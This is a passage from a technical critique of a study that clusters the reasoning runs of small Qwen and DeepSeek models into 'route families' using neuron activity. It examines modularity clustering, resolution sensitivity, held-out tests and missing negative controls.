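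Checking every possible grouping would take far too long for large graphs. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel and colleagues, 2008) introduced a quick approximation, now called the Louvain method. Each node starts in its own group. The algorithm goes through the nodes one at a time and moves each to the neighbouring group that raises modularity the most, if any move raises it. When no single move helps, it merges each group into one node and starts again on the smaller graph. The result can depend on the order in which it visits nodes, so Chen and colleagues fix that order with a random seed.

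The method can recover real groups. Blondel and colleagues applied it to 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile phone company, using only the number of calls between them. It found 36 groups of more than 10,000 customers, and in all but one, more than 85% of members spoke the same language.

Louvain can also find groups that mean little. Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) list two weaknesses of modularity in their retrospective on the original paper, which has the same main title, *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. Modularity tends to find groups even in random graphs, and it favours groups of a certain size whether or not the data have them. In the original paper's example of the size problem, thirty clusters of five fully linked nodes form a ring, with one link between each cluster and the next. The obvious answer is thirty groups, but merging neighbouring clusters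 into fifteen pairs gives a higher modularity, 0.888 against 0.876. The preferred size can be adjusted with a resolution setting, and NetworkX's *louvain_communities* produces smaller groups at settings above 1 and larger ones below it. Chen and colleagues use 1.0, and the share of pairs that fall into different families changes considerably with this choice.

Modularity also depends on relative differences in similarity, so the method can split runs into two families that are only slightly different. For example, 60 correct runs, all linked to each other, might form two equal halves, with a similarity of 0.30 between runs in the same half and 0.25 between runs in different halves. If the links are weighted by similarity, as the paper's description suggests, splitting the runs into these halves gives a modularity of 0.04. A single family gives 0, so the method would favour the split.

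### Families of one and process isomers

In the NetworkX code, each node starts in its own group and can only join the group of a node it is linked to, so any run without links stays in a group of one. A run that visits no blocks would also end up in a group of one, unless the software removes it first.

Chen and colleagues don't state whether they count these single runs as families, but one of their robustness tests shows that they do. They repeatedly drew four correct runs from each cell and found 2.3 families on average. If each family needed at least two runs, four runs could form at most two families, and the average could not exceed two.

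Counting a run with no links as its own family affects the headline figures. If 49 correct runs in a cell form one family and one run has no links, the cell counts as having several families, and 49 of its 1,225 pairs of runs (4%) are in different families. If five runs have no links and the other 45 form one family, the share rises to 19%. Neither cell would contain two routes that are each shared by several runs.

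Chen and colleagues call two runs process isomers if they belong to the same cell, are both correct, reach the same answer and fall into different route families. The term comes from chemistry, where isomers are molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements. Answers count as the same even if their notation differs, as with 1/2 and 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, only the letter has to match.

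The definition of isomers depends on the runs' families, not on how similar the two runs are to each other. Two isomers can share most of their blocks, and two runs in the same family can share none if a chain of other runs connects them. Changing the other 62 runs can also change whether a pair are isomers, because those runs help determine the links between slices, the block weights and the family boundaries.

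## How often same-answer runs split, and how the groups differ

Chen and colleagues applied this procedure to 318 problems with known answers. Four sets of 30 problems come from mathematics competitions: AIME24 and AIME25 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, BRUMO25 from a contest at Brown University, and HMMT25 from the Harvard–MIT tournament. They took the BRUMO25 and HMMT25 problems from *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on recent competitions. The other 198 problems are GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions with four options each. Because these are 62% of the collection, any overall average mostly reflects GPQA.

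The three main models are DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where 8B and 4B mean 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, or learned weights. The DeepSeek and Thinking models write out long reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct model has no separate thinking mode. All three share the Qwen3 architecture, so agreement among them is weak evidence about other kinds of model.

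The study has 954 cells (model-problem pairs) with 64 runs each, for a total of 61,052 runs after the loss of four incomplete records. About 7% of the runs hit the 32,768-token limit, and those without an answer by then counted as incorrect.

A run counts as correct if its final answer matches, whatever its reasoning. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) uses the same rule and notes that models can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. In that study, the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B matched the answer to 66 of 90 AIME problems at least once in 4,096 attempts per problem. Luck matters more on GPQA, where each question has four options and 64 random guesses would produce about 16 correct runs. Those runs would give the same letter without sharing a solution, so SliceGraph could easily place them in different families.

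### The headline figures

Chen and colleagues found more than one route family in 85.5% of the 954 cells, with a mean of 4.66 families per cell. The cross-family rate is the share of pairs of correct runs in which the two runs belong to different families. It has a mean of 76.6% and a median of 79.6% over the cells with at least two correct runs. Each cell counts equally in the mean, so a cell with two correct runs (one pair) affects it as much as a cell with 64 (2,016 pairs).

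The 95% interval for the mean is 75.6% to 77.5%. Chen and colleagues computed it by repeatedly resampling the problems, keeping the three models' cells for each problem together. The interval accounts for chance in which problems were chosen but not for choices in the method, such as the clustering resolution, which can move the rate from 36.5% to 91.5%.

The family count nearly determines the cross-family rate. If a cell has $k$ families of equal size, a second run drawn at random has a chance of about $1/k$ of coming from the same family as the first. The cross-family rate is then

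$$1 - \frac{1}{k} = 1 - \frac{1}{4.66} \approx 78.5\%.$$

The reported 76.6% is slightly lower, as one would expect if some families are larger than others. Uneven sizes can lower the rate much more. Five families with 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the runs would give 67.5%. The high average rules out the possibility that the typical cell has one dominant family and a few stray runs.

Each problem has one right answer, so all the correct runs in a cell are same-answer runs. Chen and colleagues did not form families among runs that agree on a wrong answer, so the study can't show whether a shared error comes from fewer routes than a shared correct answer. Someone who relies on voting would want to know this.

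### Problems that could not split

A cell needs at least two correct runs before it can have several families. The 85.5% figure includes cells that fail this condition. It corresponds to 816 cells out of 954, but Chen and colleagues computed the cross-family rate on only 834, and 816 is 97.8% of those. (They describe the 834 as cells with at least two correct runs in one place and at least four in another.)

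If the threshold is two, 120 of the 138 cells without several families had too few correct runs to split, and the other 18 had enough but still formed a single family. Chen and colleagues argue that SliceGraph recovers several routes when they are present and does not force them. Eighteen exceptions in 834 cells are weak evidence for this, since a method that always divided runs into groups would give almost the same result. The cross-family rate is more informative than this yes-or-no count because it varies more from cell to cell.

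The same condition affects comparisons between benchmarks. For the Instruct model, 87.9% of GPQA questions have several families, but only 50.0% of HMMT25 problems do. HMMT25 is hard for models of this size. Qwen reports that the Thinking model scores 55.5% on it and 81.3% on AIME25. If nearly every cell with two correct runs splits, the 50.0% mostly measures the share of HMMT25 problems that the Instruct model solved at least twice.

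The mean family counts can be adjusted by dividing by the number of problems that split. The result is a range, because each problem that didn't split could have either one family or none:

| Model | Benchmark | Problems with several families | Mean families, all problems | Mean families, split problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | HMMT25 | 23 of 30 | 3.97 | 4.9 to 5.2 |
| DeepSeek 8B | GPQA | 183 of 198 | 5.50 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
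| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | HMMT25 | 21 of 30 | 3.57 | 4.7 to 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GPQA | 170 of 198 | 4.60 | 5.2 to 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HMMT25 | 15 of 30 | 2.17 | 3.3 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GPQA | 174 of 198 | 4.72 | 5.2 to 5.4 |

The adjustment removes part of the gap between the benchmarks in every model. The remaining gap is largest for the Instruct model, at one to two families. Difficulty could also explain some of it, because models usually produce fewer correct runs on the hard problems they solve, and fewer runs form fewer families.

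Average accuracy is a poor predictor of how many cells can split. Chen and colleagues' earlier work on Neuron Agreement Decoding tested the same three models at a slightly lower temperature. The DeepSeek model had the lowest accuracy on GPQA there, 58.1% against 66.3% for the Thinking model, yet it has the largest share of questions with several families. A cell can split with only two correct runs in 64, and on a four-option question a model whose errors are scattered will pick the right letter a few times, while one that keeps picking the same wrong letter may never do so.

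### Larger models and a mistaken explanation

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on three further models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has a different architecture from the main models, and they ran it only on the AIME sets and GPQA. Its same-answer runs split into several families in 78.3% of 258 cells, with a mean of 3.98 families. For Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the main models, they split in 89.6% of 318 cells, with a mean of 4.64. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, an older model specialised in mathematics, they split in only 67.3% of cells, with a mean of 3.18.

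They attribute the 72B model's lower figures to saturation, meaning that it solves many of the mathematics problems almost every time, so its correct runs have little room to differ. The family counts on HMMT25 contradict this, because they average only 0.47 per problem (14 families over 30 problems). A problem that the model solved every time would have at least one family, so a saturated benchmark would average at least 1.

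The counts also limit how many HMMT25 problems the model could have solved. Four of the 30 problems had more than one family, so they account for at least eight of the 14 families. The other 26 problems had at most six families between them, so at least 20 had no family of correct runs. Unless the software discarded correct runs that visited no blocks, the model failed all 64 attempts on each of those problems.

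Results from other tests of these models are consistent with failure rather than saturation. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) reports that the 72B model solves 9 of 30 AIME24 problems when it reasons in text, and that a vote among 64 runs also solves 9. In *ScaleDiff* (2025), the 7B version averages 2.0% on HMMT25, 11.3% on AIME25 and 18.0% on BRUMO25. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests two further-trained versions of the 1.5B model, which solve only 10.0% and 16.7% of the HMMT25 problems at least once in 64 attempts.

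The 72B model also has many cells with both right and wrong answers. One analysis described below uses only cells that have at least three correct and three incorrect runs and meet some conditions on the blocks. Based on the reported percentages, about 189 of the 72B model's 318 cells qualified, compared with 147 of 318 for Qwen3-32B. A model that solved most problems nearly every time would have few such cells.

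The replications do not show that larger models use fewer routes. Same-answer runs split slightly more often in Qwen3-32B than in the smaller models, probably because it solves more problems at least twice. On GPQA, where lucky guesses are common, the 72B model's runs form several families on 86.4% of questions, a share similar to that of the other models.

Chen and colleagues did not test any frontier models. GPT-5, the best model in *MathArena*'s 2025 results, scored 95.0% on AIME and 88.3% on HMMT, far above the models in this study, and newer models are even stronger. SliceGraph needs recordings of individual neurons, so outside researchers cannot apply it to models whose weights are private. It is not yet known whether a model that reliably solves these problems would reach the same answer by one route or several.

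### What separates the families

The study's worked example is GPQA-71, a science question that the Instruct model answered by seven routes, or families, by SliceGraph's count. The families visit 38 blocks, of which 35 (92.1%) belong to only one family and three are shared by two or more. The family with the most blocks of its own has 21, so removing it would lose 55.3% of the total.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the families cover different parts of the graph with little redundancy. But the algorithm grouped the runs by their blocks, so we wouldn't expect the families to share most of them. The example describes the seven routes using these counts, which don't show whether the model used seven arguments or two arguments with different amounts of checking.

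Across the whole study, in 94.5% of the 816 cells with several families, removing the most distinctive family loses more than 10% of the cell's blocks. This result, too, requires only moderate separation between families, which the clustering already favours. For example, if a cell has five families and 60% of its blocks each belong to only one family, then even if the five have equal shares of those blocks, removing any one family loses 12% of the cell's blocks.

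Families also differ in run length. Chen and colleagues report a between-family length-variance ratio of 0.46 and take it as a sign that the families are not an artefact of length. Judging by its name, the ratio is the share of variation in run length that lies between families rather than within them. If so, 0.46 is high, because dividing 40 runs into five groups at random would put about 10% of the variation between groups. Length and family membership may be related because longer runs have more slices and so more chances to visit rare blocks. The longer runs could also be using a longer method, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the families are meaningless.

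### Blocks linked to success

Chen and colleagues next asked whether some blocks are more common in correct runs than in incorrect ones. For each block $b$, they calculated a starting score

$$v_b = (s_b - s)\sqrt{\frac{n_b}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of runs in the cell, $n_b$ is the number that visit the block, and $s$ and $s_b$ are the success rates in those two groups. Suppose 40 of 64 runs are correct, a rate of 0.625. If 16 runs visit a block and 14 of them are correct, their rate is 0.875, and the block's score is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Blocks that fewer than three runs visit, or that fewer than three runs miss, get a score of zero.

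The algorithm then spreads the scores across neighbouring blocks. Two blocks are neighbours if they share a slice or if some run goes directly from one to the other. At each of 24 steps, a block's new score is 65% of its starting score plus 35% of the current average over itself and its neighbours. Chen and colleagues call the result a reward field. The blocks in the top quarter of the positive scores form the high-value core, which can consist of several separate regions.

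Chen and colleagues computed this field in 479 cells. The core had at least two regions in 67.6% of them, and the mean over all 479 was 2.61 regions. The route families were also unevenly distributed over the regions, with a mean specialisation score of 0.59. This score is based on entropy, and is 0 if every family covers all the regions equally and 1 if each family visits only one. With two regions, a family would score 0.59 if about 92% of its coverage fell in one of them.

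Their abstract presents both results as findings about the geometry of successful reasoning. The control that they ran gives a different picture. They kept the graph, the families and the number of correct runs, but shuffled which runs counted as correct, and repeated the calculation 100 times:

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with several high-value regions | 67.6% | 85.4% |
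| Specialisation of families | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Peak of a family's own field, relative to the whole cell's | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Overlap between a family's core and the whole cell's core | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Shuffled labels produce more separate regions and more specialisation than real ones, so neither figure is evidence that successful reasoning has several separate centres. Chen and colleagues explain that shuffling scatters the high scores around the graph, so they do not use the test as a control for the number of regions. The comparison does suggest that real success is less scattered than it would be by chance, which is nearly the opposite of the abstract's claim. The relative peak of the field is the same with either set of labels, so it provides no further evidence.

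The overlap between a family's core and the core of the whole cell is the only measure that exceeds its control in the expected direction. To calculate it, the researchers recompute the field for one family at a time, treating only that family's runs as correct, and take the Jaccard similarity between the resulting core and the core of the whole cell. The overlap is 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the shuffled control. If both cores had ten blocks, they would share about three blocks at 0.17 and about two at 0.10. The middle 90% of shuffled values ranged from 0.097 to 0.105, so chance in the shuffling does not explain the difference.

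Part of that difference may still come from how the shuffle works. Families contain only runs that are correct under the real labels. After shuffling, a family of eight in a cell with 50% accuracy has only about four runs labelled correct. Its field then depends on half as many successes and contributes less to the field of the whole cell, which would reduce the overlap even if success had no connection with particular blocks. A fairer control would keep the number of correct labels in each family the same.

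Some blocks may also be linked to success simply because runs write out the correct answer there. Such a block will have a high success rate even if the same neurons are active whenever the model writes that number. This could explain the results for the DeepSeek, Thinking and Llama models, where the highest average scores are in what Chen and colleagues call answer basins, which are blocks late in the runs where most of the visiting runs agree on an answer. It fits the Instruct model less easily, because the highest scores there are in blocks that many runs visit early.

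The field has little effect on the main result. The number of high-value regions in a cell is almost uncorrelated with the number of route families (0.08). When Chen and colleagues also counted two runs as different if they visited entirely separate regions, the cross-family rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

### How families move between blocks

To restore some of the order that the route families leave out, Chen and colleagues gave each slice in a block three labels: the block's role, whether the slice falls in the early, middle or late third of the run, and whether the block is in the high-value core. There are five roles, including answer basins and the widely shared early blocks, so the labels give 30 combinations. Two end states, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers, bring the total to 32 states.

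Each run becomes a sequence of these states, with immediate repeats merged. For each family, the researchers estimated a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They compared families by total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_f, P_{f'}) = \frac{1}{2|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S}\left|P_f(i,j) - P_{f'}(i,j)\right|$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $P_f(i,j)$ is the probability that a run in family $f$ moves from state $i$ to state $j$. For example, if runs in one family move from a state to two others with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and runs in another family do so with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the distance for that state is 0.2. The formula averages these distances over all states.

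Families with only a few runs will have different transition matrices by chance. As a control, Chen and colleagues randomly reassigned the runs to families of the same sizes and recalculated the distance. In 80.9% of 403 cells, the real distance was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled distances. If family membership were unrelated to movement, about 5% of cells would pass this test. In the Llama model, 78.3% of 152 cells passed.

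Some of the difference could come from states that only one family uses, so the researchers repeated the test using only the starting states that both families visit, typically seven per pair. This time 77.4% of cells passed. The median distance was 0.206, while the median 95th percentile for shuffled families was 0.183. The families differ in how they move between states, but only slightly more than shuffled families sometimes do by chance.

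The distances are hard to interpret as effect sizes because the calculation smooths the tables. It adds half a transition to every possible move so that unobserved moves don't get a probability of zero. With 32 states, this adds 16 transitions to each row. If two families each left a state eight times, one always going to the same state and the other always going to a different one, the distance would be 0.33 instead of the 1 it would be without smoothing. The shuffled families get the same smoothing, so the comparison with them is more informative than the value of 0.206 alone.

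A larger problem is that the algorithm grouped runs into families by the blocks they visit, and the states describe those same blocks. Suppose all the runs begin in a shared early block, then those in one family go to a late answer basin and those in another go to a small side block. Grouping the runs by their blocks guarantees that the two families have different transitions out of the shared state. Shuffling the family labels mixes the two kinds of run and removes the difference, so the cell passes the test.

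Restricting the test to shared states does not solve this, because the restriction applies to the state a run leaves, not the state it enters. In this example, the move out of the early block still counts. Chen and colleagues also point out that the distance between families barely correlates (−0.07) with their specialisation. But specialisation describes only how families are distributed over the high-value regions, not the differences in visited blocks that defined the families.

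Two families can visit different blocks with the same role and position and would then look alike, so the result is not completely automatic. Shuffling the order of each run's blocks could test whether families also differ in order. Chen and colleagues shuffled the order as a stress test, but they didn't report what share of cells passed and warned against treating it as a separate finding. Their transition results are therefore compatible with families that visit different blocks but don't otherwise differ in the order of their reasoning.

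## Whether the split survives other settings and chance controls

The 76.6% cross-family rate comes from one configuration of SliceGraph. Chen and colleagues also varied the clustering settings, the number of runs, the runs that define the blocks and the description of each slice. They also compared the families with those in randomised graphs. Almost every version still divides the correct runs into several families, but the cross-family rate varies widely, and runs that share a family in one version don't reliably share one in another.

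### How the resolution setting changes the rate

The clustering step has a resolution setting, $\gamma$, which multiplies the second term of modularity:

$$Q_\gamma = \sum_{g}\left[\frac{L_g}{m} - \gamma\left(\frac{K_g}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Raising $\gamma$ makes large groups score worse, so the algorithm forms more and smaller families. Chen and colleagues tried four values, each with three thresholds for the similarity at which two runs get a link. These are the mean cross-family rates over 834 cells:

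| Resolution | Threshold 0.025 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.7% | 36.5% | 55.2% |
| 1.0 | 74.4% | 76.6% | 79.3% |
| 1.5 | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| 2.0 | 91.7% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

If all the families in a cell were the same size, the lowest rate would correspond to about 1.3 families and the highest to about 12. Chen and colleagues say that a resolution of 0.5 divides the runs too little and that 1.5 and above divide them too much, but they have no independent count of the routes to check this against. The value they use, 1.0, is a common default with no specific justification for reasoning runs.

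The threshold matters most at the lowest resolution. A higher threshold removes links, which can break the graph into disconnected pieces. Modularity is always higher when these pieces stay separate, so even a low resolution can't merge them.

At a resolution of 1.0, more than 96% of the cells have several families under all three thresholds. Chen and colleagues report that this also holds at higher resolutions, but those settings would split even runs that form no groups. Suppose a cell has 60 correct runs and every pair is equally similar. A single family gets the best score at 1.0, but at 1.5 the best score comes from putting each run in its own family, which gives a cross-family rate of 100%.

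Even a resolution of 1.0 is close to the point where this happens. At resolution $\gamma$, a split into two equal halves scores higher than a single family when the share of link weight inside the halves exceeds $1 - \gamma/2$. This threshold is 75% at a resolution of 0.5 and 50% at 1.0. A random division into halves already puts almost 50% of the weight inside them, so at 1.0 a slight unevenness is enough to produce a split. In the earlier example of 60 runs with similarities of 0.30 within halves and 0.25 between them, the share is 53.7%, so the runs form two families at 1.0 and one at 0.9.

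Modularity can also miss real groups. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) showed that maximizing modularity may merge two groups if each has fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links, where $L$ is the number of links in the whole graph. With 400 links among the correct runs, this threshold is about 14. A family of five fully linked runs has only ten internal links, so the algorithm could merge two such families even if only one link joined them. The mean of 4.66 families per cell is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of routes.

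Tuning the resolution doesn't fully solve the problem. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that low settings merge small groups and high settings split large ones. When group sizes vary, as they would in a cell with one common route and a few rare ones, there may be no setting that avoids both errors, even if other methods find the groups easily.

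Some of the other checks could hardly have changed the result. Chen and colleagues varied the scale of the link weights between slices and got the same rate each time, as they expected, because the blocks depend only on which slices have links. They also replaced the Louvain method with greedy modularity, another algorithm that maximises the same score, and found similar numbers of families. They set aside a third algorithm, label propagation, because it collapsed the family graphs. It doesn't use modularity; each node repeatedly adopts the most common label among its neighbours. Label propagation often merges densely linked graphs into one group, so the collapse isn't good evidence for a single route. Still, the only alternative they describe that doesn't maximise modularity failed to reproduce the families.

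In a more informative check, Chen and colleagues computed the block weights from the correct runs only, and the cross-family rate fell from 76.6% to 73.2%. The incorrect runs therefore have only a small effect through the weights, although they still helped form the blocks.

### Fewer correct runs

A cell with more correct runs has more chances to form families, so the rate might partly reflect a model's accuracy. To control for this, Chen and colleagues drew the same number of correct runs from each cell, ten times over, and clustered them again using the original blocks. The second column below is not from their paper. It gives the number of ways to divide that many runs into groups:

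| Correct runs drawn | Possible divisions | Mean families | Draws with several families | Cross-family rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 2.3 | 82.1% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 4,140 | 3.3 | 99.7% | 69.6% |
| 16 | about 10.5 billion | 4.4 | 100% | 75.2% |

They conclude that large numbers of correct runs don't explain the result. The figures partly support this, since even four runs usually form more than one family. The figures also show that the families are not fixed categories. If they were, the chance that two randomly sampled runs belong to different families would not depend on sample size, but the cross-family rate rises by 17 points between samples of four and sixteen runs. Some pairs of runs that share a family in a small sample must therefore belong to different families in a larger one, unless the whole rise occurs because the larger samples leave out cells with too few correct runs.

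The mean number of families was still rising at 64 runs, although about 32 runs were enough to visit nearly all of a cell's blocks. The mean would rise with sample size even if the families were fixed, because rare ones turn up only in larger samples. Chen and colleagues attribute the continuing growth to rare blocks, which also have the highest and least reliable weights.

A larger sample also gives the algorithm many more ways to divide the runs. With billions of options, some division will almost always score above zero, the score for keeping all the runs together. The rise from 82.1% to 100% could therefore come from real routes becoming visible or from the search having more ways to fit random differences.

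### Split halves and held-out runs

Chen and colleagues then divided each cell's 64 runs into two halves and clustered the correct runs in each half separately. They used 779 cells with at least two correct runs in each half. In 97.2% of these, both halves had several families. The mean cross-family rates were 75.1% and 75.7%, and within a typical cell the two halves differed by 5.1 points.

This shows that a few unusual runs did not cause the split, but it is weaker evidence that the families are real. When all correct runs are pooled, 99.7% of these cells have several families, so a method that almost always divides runs would divide both halves too. The test compared only how many families each half had and did not check whether they were the same kinds. Both halves also used blocks that came from all 64 runs.

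A stricter test removed that overlap. Chen and colleagues built the blocks from a random 32 runs and held out the other 32. They assigned each held-out slice to the block of the most similar slice from the first 32 runs, then clustered the correct held-out runs by the blocks they had visited. They did this for five random splits of each cell.

In the held-out runs, several families appeared in 91.0% of cases, compared with 97.8% in the full sample. The cross-family rate fell further, from 77.8% to 60.1%. Having fewer runs explains little of this drop, because split halves of the same size had rates of about 75%. The main difference is that the runs in the split halves were used to define the blocks and the held-out runs were not, which seems to account for about 15 points of the drop.

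Private blocks, which only one run visits, may account for some of those points if SliceGraph allows links within a run. A held-out run can't form its own block, because its slices can only join blocks from other runs. Blocks from 32 runs may also miss real distinctions that blocks from 64 runs capture. Chen and colleagues report block coverage of 95.5% for the held-out runs and conclude that the blocks generalise. But coverage can be high even when the matches are poor, because every slice has a most similar slice.

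The held-out test also shows whether the same runs stay together. Chen and colleagues compared the held-out families with the full-sample families using normalised mutual information. In its usual form, this is

$$\mathrm{NMI}(F,F') = \frac{2\,I(F;F')}{H(F)+H(F')}$$

where $F$ and $F'$ are the two sets of family labels. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain a run's label is, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one label reduces the uncertainty about the other. The score is 1 if the two groupings are identical, even if the families have different names, and 0 if one grouping gives no information about the other.

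The median score was 0.24. If each grouping had two equal families, about 78% of the runs would be in matching families, compared with 50% under random assignment. But with more families and few runs, random labels give scores well above 0. Suppose a held-out half has 20 correct runs, which the full-sample grouping splits into five equal families and the held-out grouping splits into families of 7, 7 and 6. Shuffling the labels would give an average score of about 0.20, or about 0.12 with 30 runs and equal families. A median of 0.24 may therefore be only slightly better than chance, and Chen and colleagues don't report a score corrected for chance.

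They acknowledge that the exact families are unstable and use the test only as evidence that several families are present. So whether a particular pair of runs counts as process isomers is also unstable.

### Other descriptions of a slice

Chen and colleagues also replaced the sets of active neurons with other descriptions of each slice and left the later steps unchanged. One replacement was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the slices differ most and describes each slice by its position along them. With 50 directions, the mean number of families fell from 5.14 to 3.38 for the DeepSeek model, from 4.61 to 3.33 for the Thinking model and from 4.21 to 3.00 for the Instruct model.

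They take this as evidence that PCA compresses the real structure and the neuron sets preserve it. It could equally mean that PCA removes noise and the neuron sets split single routes into several. A higher count doesn't show which description is better unless we know how many routes there are.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the family count is a poor measure of quality. Two PCA directions retain much less information than 50, yet they produced more families in all three models (3.65 for DeepSeek, 3.76 for Thinking and 3.52 for Instruct). Counting bridges as blocks raised the mean to 11.27, and in that case they treated the higher number as a fault.

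A further replacement used MiniLM, a small model that converts a passage of text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. This left only 21 of the 954 cells with a usable graph. Chen and colleagues suggest that all the slices from one problem are about the same topic, so their similarities fall in too narrow a range to separate them. That explanation is incomplete, because a mutual nearest-neighbour graph depends on the ranking of the similarities. Narrowing their range would not change the ranking, so the links would stay the same. The links would disappear only if the ranking had become close to random.

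Text may still be suitable for this kind of analysis despite the failure. *Global CoT analysis* groups sentences and shorter fragments by their text embeddings and uses a language model to decide borderline cases. On six test puzzles, it reduced runs that averaged 316 tokens to an average of 33 nodes, and the resulting graphs were somewhat predictive of whether an unfinished run would succeed. Its fragments are much shorter than SliceGraph's 256-token slices, so each is less likely to mix several steps.

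### Groups in random graphs

Modularity only partly controls for chance. It compares a grouping with the average for that same grouping over random graphs, whereas the algorithm searches for the best grouping it can find. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed how much this matters using a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link. A random division into seven groups puts about 8 links within each group. The best division puts about 36 within each, even though the graph has no real groups.

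A high modularity therefore has to be compared with the best modularity the algorithm finds in random graphs. Chen and colleagues made this comparison by rewiring. The procedure takes two links, such as A–B and C–D, and swaps their ends to give A–D and C–B. After many swaps, every node has as many links as before, but its neighbours are random. The usual measure of the difference is

$$z = \frac{Q - \overline{Q}_{\text{rewired}}}{\sigma_{\text{rewired}}}$$

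where $Q$ is the modularity of the real graph, and the other two terms are the mean and standard deviation for the rewired graphs. The median $z$ was 35.5.

The size of this number is less meaningful than it looks. Chen and colleagues used three random seeds for each kind of rewiring. If they estimated each cell's standard deviation from only three values, the estimates would be very imprecise. Assuming roughly normal values, about one cell in twenty would have an estimate below a quarter of the true standard deviation, which would make its $z$ more than four times too high. The median over many cells is more stable. Modularity in random graphs also does not follow a normal distribution (*Community detection in networks*, 2016), so $z$ does not correspond to the usual probability. Even so, a gap this large makes it very unlikely that the real links are random.

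But we shouldn't expect similarity links to be random. If slice A resembles B and B resembles C, then A will often resemble C, and the same is true of runs. A similarity graph therefore contains many triangles, and rewiring destroys most of them. The paper doesn't specify which of the two graphs Chen and colleagues rewired, but the objection applies to both. Doing better than this control shows that the graph has local structure, but not that the runs fall into distinct groups.

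A network can have much higher modularity than a random control without containing distinct groups. One example is a ring of 200 nodes, each linked to the two nearest nodes on either side. Guimerà and colleagues' formulas give it a modularity of about 0.83, compared with about 0.54 for a random graph with the same average number of links per node. Yet the ring has no boundaries, so any division of it into groups is arbitrary. Reasoning runs could vary in the same gradual way. If they differed only in how much checking they did, each run would most resemble those that did slightly more or slightly less, and the algorithm would divide this continuous range into families.

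A graph can also beat the control because of one real group, even if most of the others are spurious. In *Significant community structure via statistical tests?*, Peixoto (2021) added links to a random graph to connect six nodes to one another. The graph's modularity was significantly higher than chance ($P = 0.002$). The best grouping roughly recovered the six nodes but also contained seven spurious groups. Similarly, a high $z$ for a cell with five families could come from just one of them.

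Testing each group separately would help with this. Bagrow (2012), in *Communities and bottlenecks*, applied such a test to a network of mathematicians and their students. The Louvain method divided the network into groups with a modularity of 0.95, but only about 2.4% of the groups were significant. In an artificial tree, about 91% of the groups were significant because only a few links connected the branches, even though a tree has no densely linked parts. Bagrow cautions that a significant group differs from the chosen random model but is not necessarily meaningful.

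Another option is a clustering method that can leave a graph undivided. *Statistical inference of assortative community structures* (2020) describes methods that divide a graph only when random placement of links cannot explain its structure. Such a method could return one family for a cell with only random variation. It might still divide a continuous range like the ring, because the ring's links are not random.

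### The missing negative control

None of these tests includes a case where the correct runs are known to share one route. Every sample of 16 correct runs split into several families, so the few cells that didn't split probably had fewer correct runs. They don't show that SliceGraph would report one route when given plenty of data. The 72B model's low counts don't show this either, because on the hardest benchmark they mostly come from problems it failed to solve.

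One control would need no new runs. For each cell, a researcher could make a table of which blocks each run visits. If one run visits block A but not B, and another visits B but not A, the researcher can swap those visits. Many such swaps would scramble which blocks occur together without changing how many blocks each run visits or how many runs visit each block. The researcher could then cluster the scrambled runs. If their cross-family rate were also close to 76.6%, the original rate would not be evidence of routes.

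This would take little compute. SliceGraph's full analysis takes 2 to 5 seconds per problem on an ordinary processor, so 100 repetitions for all 954 cells would take at most about 130 hours on one machine. The scrambled version would need only the last steps of that analysis. Like rewiring, however, scrambling could not distinguish separate routes from continuous variation, because blocks would occur together more often than expected by chance in both cases.

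Problems with only one workable method would be a more direct control. A researcher could tell a model to check the numbers from 1 to 300 in order against fixed conditions, then keep only the runs that followed the instructions. The task would have to be long enough to produce about as many slices as the original problems. These runs would still differ in wording, layout and the number of repeated checks. If they formed four or five families, a typical cell in the SliceGraph study would look the same as a cell with one route.

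Researchers could also test SliceGraph on runs with a known number of routes. For the sum from 1 to 20, they could instruct some runs to use pairing and others to use the formula, then remove the instructions from the text before recording neuron activity. In practice, they would need a longer problem, since these solutions fit in one slice. *Global CoT analysis* includes a similar check of its own text-based method. One of its prompts forces a choice between two hypotheses, each with its own next steps, and the resulting graph has the expected branches. Another asks for the minimum of $x^2 + y^2$ when $x + y = 10$, and the different methods correctly converge on $x = y$. Both prompts involve more than one method. A test of SliceGraph would need sets of runs with one, two and several routes, each with the same number of correct runs, to see whether the number of families rises with the number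 of routes.

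## Evidence that correct runs agree with one another

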